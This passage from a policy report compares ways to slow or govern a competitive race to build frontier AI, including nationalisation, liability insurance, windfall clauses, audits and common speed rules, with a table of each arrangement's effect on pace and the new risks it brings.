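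This result does not hold if another country has its own project. Gan's model describes companies, but if the United States and China each had one national developer that behaved in the same way, the chance of catastrophe in the model would be 53 percent, compared with 75 percent for three competing companies and about 6 percent for one developer. Results differ on whether merging many companies into two national projects would help. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that fewer competitors make a race safer, but in Polborn's model two rivals are more dangerous than ten. Nationalisation would therefore improve safety most if governments had already agreed not to race, in which case they could also restrain private companies.

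*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that officials in a race between states might accept a risk of more than 10 percent of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. The race would also encourage secrecy and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety. Taking profit out of the decision would therefore not necessarily make it more cautious. Companies might take the same risk, however, so this does not prove that governments would be worse.

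Nationalisation would also be expensive. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together plan nearly six times as much capital spending for 2026 as the United States would spend in a year at the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP. A government could rent the data centres instead, but it would still depend on the companies.

Politicians might take over a successful AI company to get its money or please voters, whether or not that made anyone safer. Bostrom points out that such a company could earn enormous profits with few employees while the public blamed it for unemployment. With so few employees, it might lack the political protection that defence contractors get by spreading factories and jobs across the country.

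### Comparing the options

The effects on pace listed in the table are judgements based on the models and cases above. Most of these arrangements have never been tried on frontier AI.

| Arrangement | Cause of risk it acts on | Effect on pace | New risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability and compulsory insurance | Companies ignore harm to outsiders | Delays releases that look dangerous to insurers | Insurers misjudge a danger they have never seen |
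| Windfall clause | The winner's prize is too large | Slower if all rivals sign | The winner breaks its promise |
| Audits, as in the White House Accord | Outsiders can't check safety work | Little change, or slightly faster | False confidence in a company that passes |
| Common rule on speed | Each company fears falling behind | Much slower if enforced | Cheating, less competition and a lead for foreign rivals |
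| Immediate publication | One company can get ahead | Much slower in the ideal case | Misuse of the published methods |
| Cautious public developer | A careless company may finish first | Depends on how companies respond | Another competitor in the race |
| Open global investment | Countries fear being left with nothing | Probably a little slower between countries | More people profit from speed |
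| Government pressure without ownership | Officials see a specific danger | Can stop a model within days | Officials use the power for other purposes |
| Nationalisation | Companies in one country compete | Slower only without a foreign rival | A race between states and too much power in few hands |

Some of these arrangements would work better together. Auditors could check whether companies were obeying a common rule, and an insurer could refuse to cover a company that failed its audit. Others conflict. Bostrom's proposal would work less well if politicians kept nationalisation as an option, because foreign investors will not put much money into a company that its government might seize.
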